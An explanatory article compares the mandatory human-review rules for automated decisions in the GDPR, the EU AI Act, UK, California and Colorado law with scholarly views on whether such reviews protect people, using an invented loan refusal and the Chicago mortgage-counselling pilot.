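# Do mandatory human reviews of automated decisions protect anyone?

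## What a mandatory human review is and where the law requires one

A mandatory human review is a legal requirement that, when an organisation uses an automated system to decide about someone, a person must at some point look at the case and be able to change the result. The rules concern *consequential decisions*, meaning decisions that grant, deny or change something important to someone, such as credit, a benefit or a job. France's data-protection law of 1978 already barred public bodies and companies from deciding about a person based solely on a computer-made profile. The European Union adopted the principle in a 1995 directive and then in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The United Kingdom has since rewritten its own version, and California and Colorado passed laws in 2026 that take effect in 2027.

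### One loan refusal, step by step

In an invented example, a nurse applies for a €12,000 loan on a bank's website. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an automated system to make decisions about people. Its software takes her income, rent and credit file and produces a *system output*, which can be a score, a ranking, a flag or a recommendation. Here the output is a score of 540, below the cut-off of 580, and a recommendation to refuse the loan. The score is low because her credit file still lists a debt she paid off two years ago as unpaid.

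A loan officer now reviews the case before any decision takes effect, which is called *prior review*. Her screen shows the score, the recommendation and a summary of the file. If she compares the old debt with the nurse's bank statements, she will find the mistake and can grant the loan. Departing from the system's output in this way is called an *override*. An override can also be unjustified, as when an officer who dislikes an applicant's postcode refuses a loan that the system recommended.

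Suppose instead that the officer glances at the 540 and agrees with it. She may trust the score more than it deserves. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Or she may have no opinion about the score, because she has eighty files to close by evening and her manager counts them. That is *rubber-stamping*, approving a system's outputs as a formality without judging the case. The file looks the same either way, although training might help against automation bias and will do little for an officer with eighty files to close.

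After the bank sends the refusal, the nurse writes back with a letter from her old creditor confirming the repayment and asks for a person to look again. A second employee then carries out this *review on request*. If he also says no, she can still appeal outside the bank, to an ombudsman, a regulator or a court. Both reviews, by contrast, are done by the bank's own employees.

### Before or after, every case or only the refusals

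Prior review can stop a mistake before it does harm. That matters more for a worker facing dismissal, who would lose her pay, than for someone who can apply to another bank next week. It also requires nothing from the affected person, who doesn't even need to know that a system scored her. But the reviewer usually sees only what the deployer already holds, which is often the same data the system used. Review on request allows new evidence, such as the creditor's letter, but it helps only people who learn that they can ask, understand why the decision went against them, and find the time to write.

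A deployer can review every case or only the adverse ones, which takes far less staff time. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the nurse's bank decides 10,000 applications a month and refuses 3,000 of them, and that a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing every application takes about 1,670 hours a month, and reviewing only the refusals takes 500. If the bank reviews refusals only on request, and 2 per cent of refused applicants ask, it needs ten hours. These differences explain much about which kind of review businesses will accept.

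When only adverse decisions are reviewed, a reviewer can turn a refusal into an approval but never the reverse, so applicants can only gain, at least until the bank responds by raising its cut-off. Reviews may also affect people whose files no reviewer opens. Staff who run the scoring system may clean up the credit data first if they know that a colleague will check its refusals. Such a change in the first decision-maker's behaviour is called a *deterrent effect*. The bank may instead resort to *avoidance*, which means changing a product, a process or a label so that the mandatory review no longer applies.

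### What a review might protect

Most obviously, a human review could protect people by making decisions more accurate. If that is its purpose, a review is worth having when it turns wrong refusals into right approvals more often than the reverse, and counting outcomes would be enough to tell whether it does.

Legislators often also want to protect a person's right to be heard. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' press release *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, argues that people who lose out on housing or a job "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision" and should have a chance to correct mistakes. Correcting mistakes makes decisions more accurate, but the argument for telling people the criteria would hold even if every decision were right. A nurse who really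 did owe the money might still be entitled to put her side to somebody and get an answer, and a review could give her that without reversing the decision.

A human review can also protect the deployer legally. A loan officer's signature can take a decision outside a rule on automated decisions, or provide evidence that the bank followed one, even if the officer never read the file. This protection is easy to overlook because it looks the same from the outside as the other two. A law can provide it in full without providing either of the others, and how far current laws allow that depends on their wording.

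### Five laws compared

| Law | Who reviews | When | Powers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Someone acting for the deployer | On request, after certain decisions made solely by automated means | The affected person can state a view and contest the decision; the article lists no powers for the reviewer | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | People whom the deployer assigns, with competence, training and authority | While the system is in use; no fixed point in each case | Disregard, override or reverse an output; stop the system | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
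| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Someone acting for the deployer | On request, after a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The affected person can make representations and contest the decision; no list of powers for the reviewer | February 2026 |
| SB 947 (California) | A human whom the employer directs | Before discipline or dismissal that relies primarily on a system output | Corroborate the output, or bar its use | 1 July 2027 |
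| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | A trained individual whom the deployer designates | On request, after an adverse outcome, to the extent commercially reasonable | Approve, modify or override the decision | 1 January 2027 |

### The European rules

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the deployer must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express a view, and a way to contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

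Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If the loan officer really weighed the nurse's case, the article does not apply, and the nurse has no right under it to have a person review the decision. So the GDPR does not strictly require human review before a decision, but a bank can avoid Article 22 by providing it. This gives the bank a reason to include an officer, but its only particular reason to make that officer effective is the risk that a regulator will treat a token approval as no human involvement. The Court of Justice narrowed this exemption in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, ruling that a credit score can itself count as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

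The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which reversed the starting point. Deployers may now generally make significant decisions by automated means alone, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The act also adds a test for "solely" automated decisions, which are those taken with no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what qualifies. In practice the nurse's position is similar under the act and the GDPR, because under both her right to a review depends on how little the first officer did.

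The EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulates the system and the people around it more than the single decision. Its strictest duties, short of a ban, apply to "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives as examples software that sorts job applicants' CVs and credit scoring that denies someone a loan. Article 14 requires the companies that build such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the article uses the term), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

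These conditions for an overseer are demanding, and more detailed than anything in Article 22. Yet neither article obliges anyone to look at each refusal. The act comes closest with remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For credit decisions, a bank could plausibly comply by having a team monitor the system's overall behaviour and step in when something looks wrong. The nurse's wrongly listed debt would not show up in an overall figure. The AI Act also doesn't give her a right to demand a review, though it does contain a right to an explanation.

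The duties will also apply later than older accounts of the act say. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and changed the timetable. According to the National Law Review, it moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment and credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. The duties apply to high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amended application clause, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, sets separate dates for the first three sections of the act's third chapter. Articles 14 and 26 are in the second and third of those sections, so both moved.

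One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. Companies that follow such standards are legally presumed to comply with the act. By October 2026, one standard, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development. So until December 2027, the GDPR is a European applicant's main protection against an unreviewed refusal.

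### California: a human must corroborate

California's SB 947 is much narrower but stricter within its field. Senator Jerry McNerney's office described it in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) as the first such law in the United States, meant to prevent abuses of AI at work. It became law on 30 September 2026. The enacted text, available in CalMatters' bill database as *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from using automated systems to break labour or civil rights law, to infer an employee's protected status (race or religion, for example), or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and act against them for it. Its review and notice duties cover only discipline and dismissal, so it gives no review to borrowers or to job applicants whom a system screens out.

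An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on a system output, a term the act doesn't define, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. But the list is optional, and the reviewer may also corroborate the decision with the data that the employer "collected or used to produce" the output, so the review can miss errors in that data. For example, if a faulty scanner drops a third of a warehouse worker's scans and the system flags the worker as slow, a reviewer who checks the scan log will see the same low count.

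The stronger provision bars the employer from using the output for the decision if the employer cannot corroborate it or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer can still dismiss the worker, but only on other grounds. None of the other four laws restricts the deployer in this way.

An employer that relied primarily on a system must tell the employee so in a separate written notice delivered with the decision. The notice must state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and must give a human contact for questions. Employees can ask for a description of their own data that the system used, but the act gives them no right to a second review. If the first review missed the problem, the worker with the faulty scanner would be left with the decision and a notice confirming that a human had checked it.

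Enforcement became weaker as the bill was amended. Earlier versions let workers sue for damages and required the state's Labor Commissioner to enforce the law. In the final text, the commissioner "may" enforce it, public prosecutors can bring cases, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation, although a court can also grant injunctions and punitive damages. The bill's coverage also narrowed. California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis from June, describes a bill that also covered "deactivation", which usually means cutting a gig worker off from a platform. The review and notice duties now mention only discipline and termination of employees. Unions can waive the whole law in a collective agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management by other means.

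One procedural rule favours the worker. Once someone shows that a system played a part in the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it met the review and notice duties. This gives employers a reason to keep records of their reviews. (The clause still speaks of a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", apparently a leftover from the earlier drafts, and an employer's lawyer could argue about whether it reaches an ordinary dismissal.)

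### Colorado: four elements and a limit

Colorado comes closest to giving the nurse what she asked for. Its governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, replacing a broader 2024 AI law, according to the official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The new law covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services and benefits, with large exemptions for insurers and health-care organisations that follow other rules.

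Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as signed, has a broader trigger than European law. It applies whenever a system "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. A loan officer's involvement therefore does not take the case outside the law, whereas it can under Article 22. The applicant also need not be refused outright, because markedly worse terms than similar customers get can count as an adverse outcome. Within thirty days of such an outcome, the deployer must describe the system's role in plain language and explain the person's rights, which include an opportunity for "meaningful human review and reconsideration".

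The statute defines that phrase. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must meet four conditions:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training for the review;
- not default to the system output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went in and the main factors behind it.

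These conditions describe a competent reviewer well. The first alone would require the second employee to read the nurse's bank statements and her creditor's letter. The third is more unusual because it prohibits a habit of mind. An employee who defaulted to the score may leave the same file as one who weighed the case and agreed with the score, so regulators have had to devise indirect tests to tell them apart.

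The deployer owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute does not define the phrase, and the official summary omits it. A lender with 3,000 refusals a month might argue that spending ten minutes on each request costs more than a small loan earns. If that argument succeeds, the right is weakest where decisions are numerous and each is worth little, which is also where automation is most attractive. The act sets no deadline for completing a review. Its right to correct data does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, so the nurse can have the old debt removed from her file but needs the review to have her score of 540 reconsidered.

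Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists draft rules on 11 August 2026 and a comment period running to 26 October. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. People who never got their review cannot sue under it, and a deployer that breaks the rules usually gets sixty days to fix the violation before enforcement. The legislature set aside $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would need an extra four-tenths of one employee.

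Compliance with Colorado's act is no defence under any other law, so a bank that discriminates cannot escape liability just by showing that people reviewed its decisions. A record of careful reviews might still help the bank in court, but only as evidence.

### Why compare reviews with counselling and disclosure

Most of these rules are too new for their effects to have been measured, but researchers have compared what people and firms did with and without two older kinds of mandatory step. A *counselling mandate* requires a person to see a counsellor or adviser before a transaction can go ahead. A *disclosure mandate* requires an organisation to give people specified information. Like a review, each adds a step before a decision becomes final, takes somebody's time, and can become a formality. The comparison is weak in one important way, because counselling and disclosure inform the affected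 person, who can then walk away from a bad loan, whereas a reviewer acts for the deployer and affects the decision directly. If borrowers ignore a leaflet, that is poor evidence that a loan officer will ignore a bank statement. Findings about firms should apply better, especially those on how they redesign products to avoid a required step, because a bank facing a review rule has similar reasons to try. The evidence on disclosure also applies directly to part of the new American laws, because the notices that California and Colorado require are themselves a form of mandatory disclosure. In Colorado, the review begins only if someone reads the notice and asks for it.

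## Four answers to whether required review protects people

Union leaders and many legislators think a required human review protects people. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that it mostly gives the public a false sense of security. Employers' associations object to the cost of review, and some economists and lawyers add that people who overrule a good system tend to make its decisions worse. A group of researchers in Germany thinks a review protects people if, and only if, the reviewer meets four requirements. These positions partly overlap, and a few writers hold more than one.

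### Review protects, because a person can ask why

The California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026), in its April analysis of SB 947, retells a case that the BBC reported in 2018. A worker named Diallo found that his entry pass had stopped working. The company's computer systems then locked him out, and someone eventually escorted him from the building. His previous manager, whom the company had laid off, had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system, so the software dismissed Diallo automatically. The company took three weeks to find the cause, and Diallo lost three weeks' pay.

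Supporters of the bill conclude from Diallo's case that a person should check before a machine dismisses anyone. But Diallo had a human manager throughout, and that manager could do nothing. The case supports a required review only if the reviewer has the power to stop the process.

The California Federation of Labor Unions, the bill's sponsor, argues from the things that systems fail to record. Amazon's Flex drivers deliver parcels through an app, which according to the federation penalises them for delays even when a traffic jam or a locked gate was to blame. Late deliveries can lead the app to dismiss a driver automatically. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) describes a company whose van cameras marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, which cost the drivers a bonus. In the Flex example the parcel really was late. The system had the lateness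 but lacked the reason, and a reviewer can get the reason by asking the driver. (Flex drivers are contractors, so the final text of SB 947 will not help them.)

The federation also argues that fully automated decisions are already common. It cites a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60 per cent of managers said they used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals. A fifth of those managers, which would be about one in eight of all those surveyed, let it decide without human input.

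A person can also hear a reason that the system's designers never thought of. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) repeats the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) build a legal proposal on this kind of case. Most American proposals rely on rules set in advance for whole systems. Kaminski and Urban would add an individual right to contest a decision, modelled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of notice and a hearing before the state takes something from a person.

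Other supporters say people are owed a human answer whether or not it changes the result. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, asked the governor in a statement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office to "protect the dignity of work" by signing the bill. Solove and Matsumi (2023) make a more theoretical case in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They criticise the common argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement, and reply that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations.

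Data protection authorities also support human review, but with more reservations than the unions, and they acknowledge that a deployer can meet the requirement badly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published a checklist on human intervention in May 2026. EDPS (2026) recommends formal and fail-safe oversight for high-risk uses, allows lighter arrangements elsewhere, and warns that effectiveness "depends significantly on how it is designed". Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) now describes the country's rules as a "right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy (2026). In a draft assessment of its new guidance, ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement "meaningful human involvement" inconsistently.

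### Is anyone owed a human decision?

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has made the most thorough attempt among these writers to justify a right to a human decision, and he concludes that it has no general justification. He considers only decisions by the state, partly because they can take away people's liberty or basic income, so the case for a human decision should be strongest there. He also points out that every current system already involves people, who choose its data and design. The right therefore means something only if it requires human judgement after the system has classified a particular person.

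One possible ground is that people have an interest in taking part in decisions about them. Huq doubts that existing law recognises such an interest for its own sake. Even a criminal defendant usually takes part through a lawyer, and one without a lawyer must follow formal rules that leave little room for personal expression. Huq also does not accept that a human decision is always more dignified. A benefits claimant might prefer a machine to exposing her failings to a powerful stranger who judges her in a few minutes and may dislike her. He adds that the wish for a human listener may fade as people grow used to machines. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on his article, makes the same prediction.

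Huq acknowledges that this part of his argument depends on what people want. Experiments on job applicants' preferences are directly relevant. But even if most claimants preferred a machine, review on request would not force anyone to deal with a human.

Another ground is that a system judges the nurse by what other people with similar files did, when she deserves a decision about herself. Huq answers that human decision-makers also rely on generalisations. He grants that evidence about the individual matters when the state blames or punishes someone, because people have no reason to behave well if they would be penalised for their group's record anyway. But most state systems predict what will happen rather than establish what someone did. That reply fits a credit score reasonably well but fits a dismissal for misconduct much less well, because the employer is then claiming that the worker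 did something.

Huq takes the possibility of giving reasons more seriously. He accepts that Taylor may have been the only person with the information needed to correct her case, and that agencies sometimes have a financial motive to leave bad records uncorrected. But he objects that a rule that helps Taylor might produce more mistakes in other people's cases. This is also the main argument of those who think review makes good systems worse.

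He would still leave decisions to people where there is nothing measurable to predict, as may be true of a teacher's contribution to pupils' progress, or where the decision requires moral judgement. Those exceptions could cover many decisions. Whether a late delivery justifies dismissal, for example, is partly a moral question, even if the lateness is on record.

### Review gives false security

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of systems used by governments. They include bills, laws, official guidance, and the manuals and court cases surrounding two controversial kinds of American tool, which score criminal defendants and screen reports of child neglect. Twenty of the 41, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22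 of the GDPR does. Others are stricter. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State allows agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

Green criticizes these policies for assuming that people can oversee such systems, when the vast majority of the research Green reviews suggests that people cannot reliably do so. The policies rarely cite evidence that people can. When they do cite research on how people work with algorithms, it is usually to express doubts, particularly about people relying too much on a system's advice.

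The other flaw follows from this one. If people cannot catch a system's mistakes, a rule that allows the system as long as a person watches it can do harm, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable and helps it get adopted. Suppose a city wants to use software that flags benefit claims as fraudulent, and critics say that it flags too many honest families. The city replies that a caseworker will check every flag, and the council approves the purchase without finding out how often the software is wrong or whether caseworkers notice. Without the promise of human checks, the council might have demanded that information first.

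When something then goes wrong, the caseworker's name is on the file, even though the caseworker did not choose the software, set its threshold or decide how many flags to check in a day. Green argues that oversight policies let vendors and agencies push responsibility down to low-level staff. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the organisation and its technology.

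Green's remedy is *institutional oversight*, which moves the main check from the single decision to the decision to adopt the system. It has two stages:

1. The agency justifies in writing why it should use an algorithm for this purpose at all. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, the agency may not use it, even with a human reviewer. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it must show evidence that this kind of oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions.
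2. The agency publishes the justification, and cannot use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it through a democratic process.

Green's proposal would still allow human review but put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to test its reviewers before relying on them, much as it might test the software.

This is a strong argument about governments, but it is harder to apply to the nurse's bank, which has no electorate to approve its scoring system. A regulator could demand the same evidence, though that would replace democratic approval with an expert's. Institutional oversight also judges the system as a whole, and a carefully justified system could still refuse her over a repaid debt. The second flaw depends on the first. If reviewers in some settings do catch mistakes, human oversight provides real security there, and only Green's concern about who takes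 the blame remains.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Jeremias Adam-Prassl (2026) reaches a similar verdict from European law. He considers the motives behind Article 22, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He would protect people's ability to act for themselves by involving humans "before, after, and above the loop", as well as or instead of a person within it. The EDPS has accepted part of this criticism but kept the requirement. Its paper on human oversight lists twelve "myths" about automated decisions, including the belief that human supervision means a decision isn't automated, according to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025).

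### Review makes good systems worse and costs money

Some critics argue that mandatory review can make an accurate system worse. Huq thinks the evidence shows that machines often make fewer mistakes than people in high-volume predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court. A reviewer who can change the outputs may correct some errors but will also introduce others. If the new errors outnumber the corrections, the review is what the legal scholar Adam Samaha calls "undue process", a safeguard that harms the people it is meant to protect.

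This can happen even with quite good reviewers. If 5 per cent of the bank's 3,000 monthly refusals are wrong, or 150, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of those mistakes, 90 people get the loans they should have had. If the reviewers also overturn 4 per cent of the 2,850 correct refusals, the bank lends to 114 people who cannot repay, and the number of wrong decisions rises from 150 to 174.

More generally, let *e* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong refusals that reviewers overturn, and *f* the share of correct refusals that they overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

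*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

With the bank's figures, *f* has to stay below about 3.2 per cent. If the bank improves its system so that only 2 per cent of refusals are wrong, the limit falls to about 1.2 per cent. Reviewers therefore have to become more accurate as the system does, or they will add more errors than they remove. The formula counts all errors equally, which people may reasonably dispute. Someone who thinks a wrong refusal is twice as bad as a wrong approval would count the review above as a gain, 180 against 114.

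Huq's main historical example is American sentencing. Federal judges had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm on paper, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Huq cites the economist Crystal Yang, who found that differences between judges then doubled, so a defendant assigned to a harsh judge could receive six more months. Some studies also found wider racial gaps. Huq also cites research showing that probation officers made a risk score's predictions less accurate when they overrode it. The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li raise similar doubts about managers who overrule hiring tests. The sentencing example is weaker than it looks because there is no correct sentence to compare a judge's decision with. Judges who differ more may be making more mistakes, or some may be considering circumstances that the guidelines ignored. Huq considers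 the second, more hopeful explanation but doubts it.

If overrides do more harm than good, the money would be better spent on the system itself. Huq suggests frequent audits because individual complaints are too erratic a safeguard. He proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court. At a minimum, the system would have to avoid flawed training data, meet the industry's usual standards of performance, and respect privacy, equality and due process. Huq admits that this standard needs more work. Its value to the nurse would depend largely on whether it covers errors in her own file, because a score can be accurate across thousands of applicants and still be wrong about her.

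A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce raised more practical objections to the bill as it stood in April 2026, according to the Senate committee's analysis. That version would have required an employer to conduct an independent investigation whenever a system's output "assisted" with discipline or dismissal. The coalition complained that this applied equally whether the output contributed 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the decision. It expected higher costs for employers and consumers, and lawsuits against even the smallest firms over any misstep. It also warned that the bill would discourage the development of tools that could reduce bias in decisions. The committee's summary includes no estimate of what one investigation would cost.

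Other opponents said that the protection already existed. Cities and counties pointed out that union contracts let many public employees appeal personnel decisions, and said that nobody had shown them examples of local governments misusing these systems. Uber and Lyft objected that a 2020 ballot measure, Proposition 22, already guaranteed drivers an appeal, and that a 2025 law left the details to collective bargaining. They also said that passengers could be at risk if new rules made it harder to remove a dangerous driver. Governor Gavin Newsom had used a similar argument in October 2025 when he vetoed an earlier version, SB 7. He wanted to see first how well the state's new privacy regulations dealt with the problem.

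By the time Newsom signed the 2026 bill, the requirement for an independent investigation had been reduced to the duty to corroborate, and only for decisions that rely primarily on an output. These changes answer much of businesses' argument about cost. They also make Green's objection more pressing, since a cheaper review is more likely to find nothing.

### Review protects under conditions that can be tested

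In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) try to say what an effective reviewer needs. They take the goal to be reducing the risks that a system creates, and derive four conditions for achieving it. There must be an action that would avert the harm, and the reviewer must know about it, be able to carry it out and want to do so.

*Causal power* means that the reviewer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A loan officer lacks it if she can mark a refusal as mistaken but the bank's software sends the refusal letter anyway. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options". In the nurse's case, an officer has enough causal power if she can set the score aside and grant the loan, even if she cannot repair the scoring model.

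*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what the reviewer can do about it. An officer who sees only the score of 540 doesn't have this. She needs to know that an old debt lowered the score, and she needs the bank statements or the creditor's letter to find out that the nurse repaid it. She doesn't need to understand every detail of the model. Sterz and colleagues say that imperfect knowledge is enough if it lets the reviewer achieve the purpose.

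*Self-control* means that the reviewer can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. This covers more than willpower. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who supervises a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. A benefits caseworker who has confirmed two hundred correct fraud flags in a row may be just as inattentive when the first false one arrives, even though she has the authority to reject it and the evidence is on her screen.

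*Fitting intentions* means the reviewer wants to do what the role is for. A caseworker may be alert, well informed and free to restore a family's payments, but if his bonus depends on how many payments he stops, he has a reason to leave a flag in place even when he can see it is wrong. The loan officer who refuses applicants because she dislikes their postcode also fails this condition while meeting the other three.

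Sterz and colleagues argue that meeting the first three conditions is enough to make someone morally responsible, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. This bears on the moral crumple zone. If a bank denies its officer the power, the knowledge or the working conditions to correct a mistake, on this account she was not an effective reviewer and, assuming she meant well, is not morally responsible for the mistake. An organisation cannot consistently blame the reviewer while claiming that the review was inadequate through no fault of its own.

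The conditions can also be used to compare laws. Colorado's definition of a meaningful review does well on power and knowledge. It does little for self-control beyond barring reviewers from defaulting to the output, and it sets no limit on how many cases a reviewer handles in a day. California's act is weak on knowledge, because the reviewer may rely on the system's own data. Some employers may do more than the act requires, because Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), a consultancy's notice to employers, says the reviewer must use information from outside the system. Neither law deals directly with a reviewer's motives. The EDPS comes closer, because its conditions for effective oversight, as summarized by Fox Rothschild (2025), include the freedom to act independently "without fear of repercussions", which would protect an officer whose manager questions every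 override.

Critics can fairly say that words like "sufficient" and "suitable" leave the difficult part open, but a regulator could turn most of the conditions into tests. It could look at what happens to a file after an override, insert cases with known mistakes to see whether reviewers find them, and compare the number of files with the hours available. Intentions are harder to observe, although pay and promotion rules give some indication. Sterz and colleagues also say that their definition, which is based on reducing risk, is only one possible definition. A reviewer could meet all four conditions without ever speaking to the nurse, which would not satisfy anyone who thinks she is owed a hearing.

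They are also more hopeful about the research than Green is, calling it mixed and citing cases in which human operators caught a system's errors. In one promising design, the machine produces a short list of answers that has a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the list has only one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. This made the joint decisions more accurate on certain tasks, which is evidence that the division of labour can be improved. However, the evidence comes from classification tasks, and an error like the nurse's repaid debt could distort the machine's list.

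### Where the four views disagree

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether a hearing is worth having when it changes nothing. Much of the rest is about four questions that evidence can help answer.

- **Do mandatory steps work by informing or by deterring?** A review informs if the officer learns about the repaid debt, and it deters if the bank cleans up its credit data in advance. Green and the business groups mostly argue about what happens in the reviewed case, so a large deterrent effect would weaken both of their positions. Huq recognises a related possibility, that a required human makes it more costly for the state to use its powers and so leads it to use them less.

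- **Can reviewers spot errors?** The unions assume that they can, and Green thinks that they mostly cannot. For those who fear that overrides make things worse, it matters just as much how often reviewers reject a correct output. Sterz and colleagues would expect the answer to vary with the reviewer's powers, information and workload, so a single average across all settings would not settle the matter for them.

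- **Can anyone outside the organisation tell a real review from a formality?** If not, a law based on the four conditions is unenforceable, and deployers have every reason to choose the cheaper formality. If regulators can tell, much of Green's concern about false security becomes a problem of enforcement.

- **Would the same effort do more elsewhere?** The bank could spend the hours that reviewing every refusal would take on auditing its credit data instead, and a single correction at the source might help hundreds of applicants with the same kind of error. But an audit that samples a few hundred files could easily miss the nurse's, while a review on request would at least begin with her letter.

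## What compulsory counselling has changed

In September 2006 Illinois began requiring some mortgage applicants in Chicago to see a counsellor before they could borrow. The scheme lasted only 20 weeks, but it exempted some borrowers, lenders and neighbourhoods, so economists could compare them with those it covered. The comparison gives unusually clear evidence on whether a mandatory step works by informing people or by deterring the organisations they deal with. The United States also requires counselling before bankruptcy, and the United Kingdom requires advice before a worker gives up certain company pensions. The evidence on those two mandates is thinner, but it shows what can go wrong when the session comes too late or the adviser profits from recommending one option.

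### The Chicago pilot

Illinois already had laws against predatory lending, which usually means lending on abusive terms. Those laws applied to loans with particular features, and lenders had learned to avoid those features. When regulators targeted balloon mortgages, in which a large sum falls due at the end, lenders switched to loans whose rate was fixed for two or three years and then rose steeply. So the legislature tried a rule that depended partly on the borrower. House Bill 4050 set up a four-year pilot in ten neighbouring zip codes, covering loans from state-licensed lenders. Federally chartered banks were exempt because Illinois had no power over them.

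A group of five economists studied the pilot in papers that appeared between 2009 and 2020. As Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues (2014), in *The Effectiveness of Mandatory Mortgage Counseling*, explain, the duty to attend depended on the applicant's credit score, which can run from 300 to 850:

- Applicants with scores of 620 or below had to attend whatever loan they chose.
- Applicants with scores from 621 to 650 had to attend if they chose an interest-only loan, a loan whose rate could change within three years, a loan without full proof of income, or a repeat refinancing within twelve months.
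- Applicants with any score had to attend if the loan let the debt grow over time, carried a penalty for early repayment, or had closing costs above 5 per cent.

The lender paid the $300 fee, although brokers reportedly tried to pass it on. A counsellor certified by the federal housing department spent one to two hours reviewing the offer, checking the borrower's income and expenses, and warning of common pitfalls. The borrower could ignore the advice, but the counsellor also entered the findings in a state database. The county would not register a mortgage from the area without a certificate of counselling or exemption, and a lender that got the paperwork wrong could lose its right to foreclose. The session was mainly a chore for the borrower, but it meant that an outsider reported problems with the lender's loans to the state.

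Forty-one counsellors saw about 1,200 borrowers and told roughly half of them that they could not afford the loan or could barely afford it. In 22 per cent of cases the interest rate was more than three percentage points above the market rate, and in 9 per cent the counsellors saw signs of fraud. Most borrowers with adjustable-rate offers did not understand that their payments could change.

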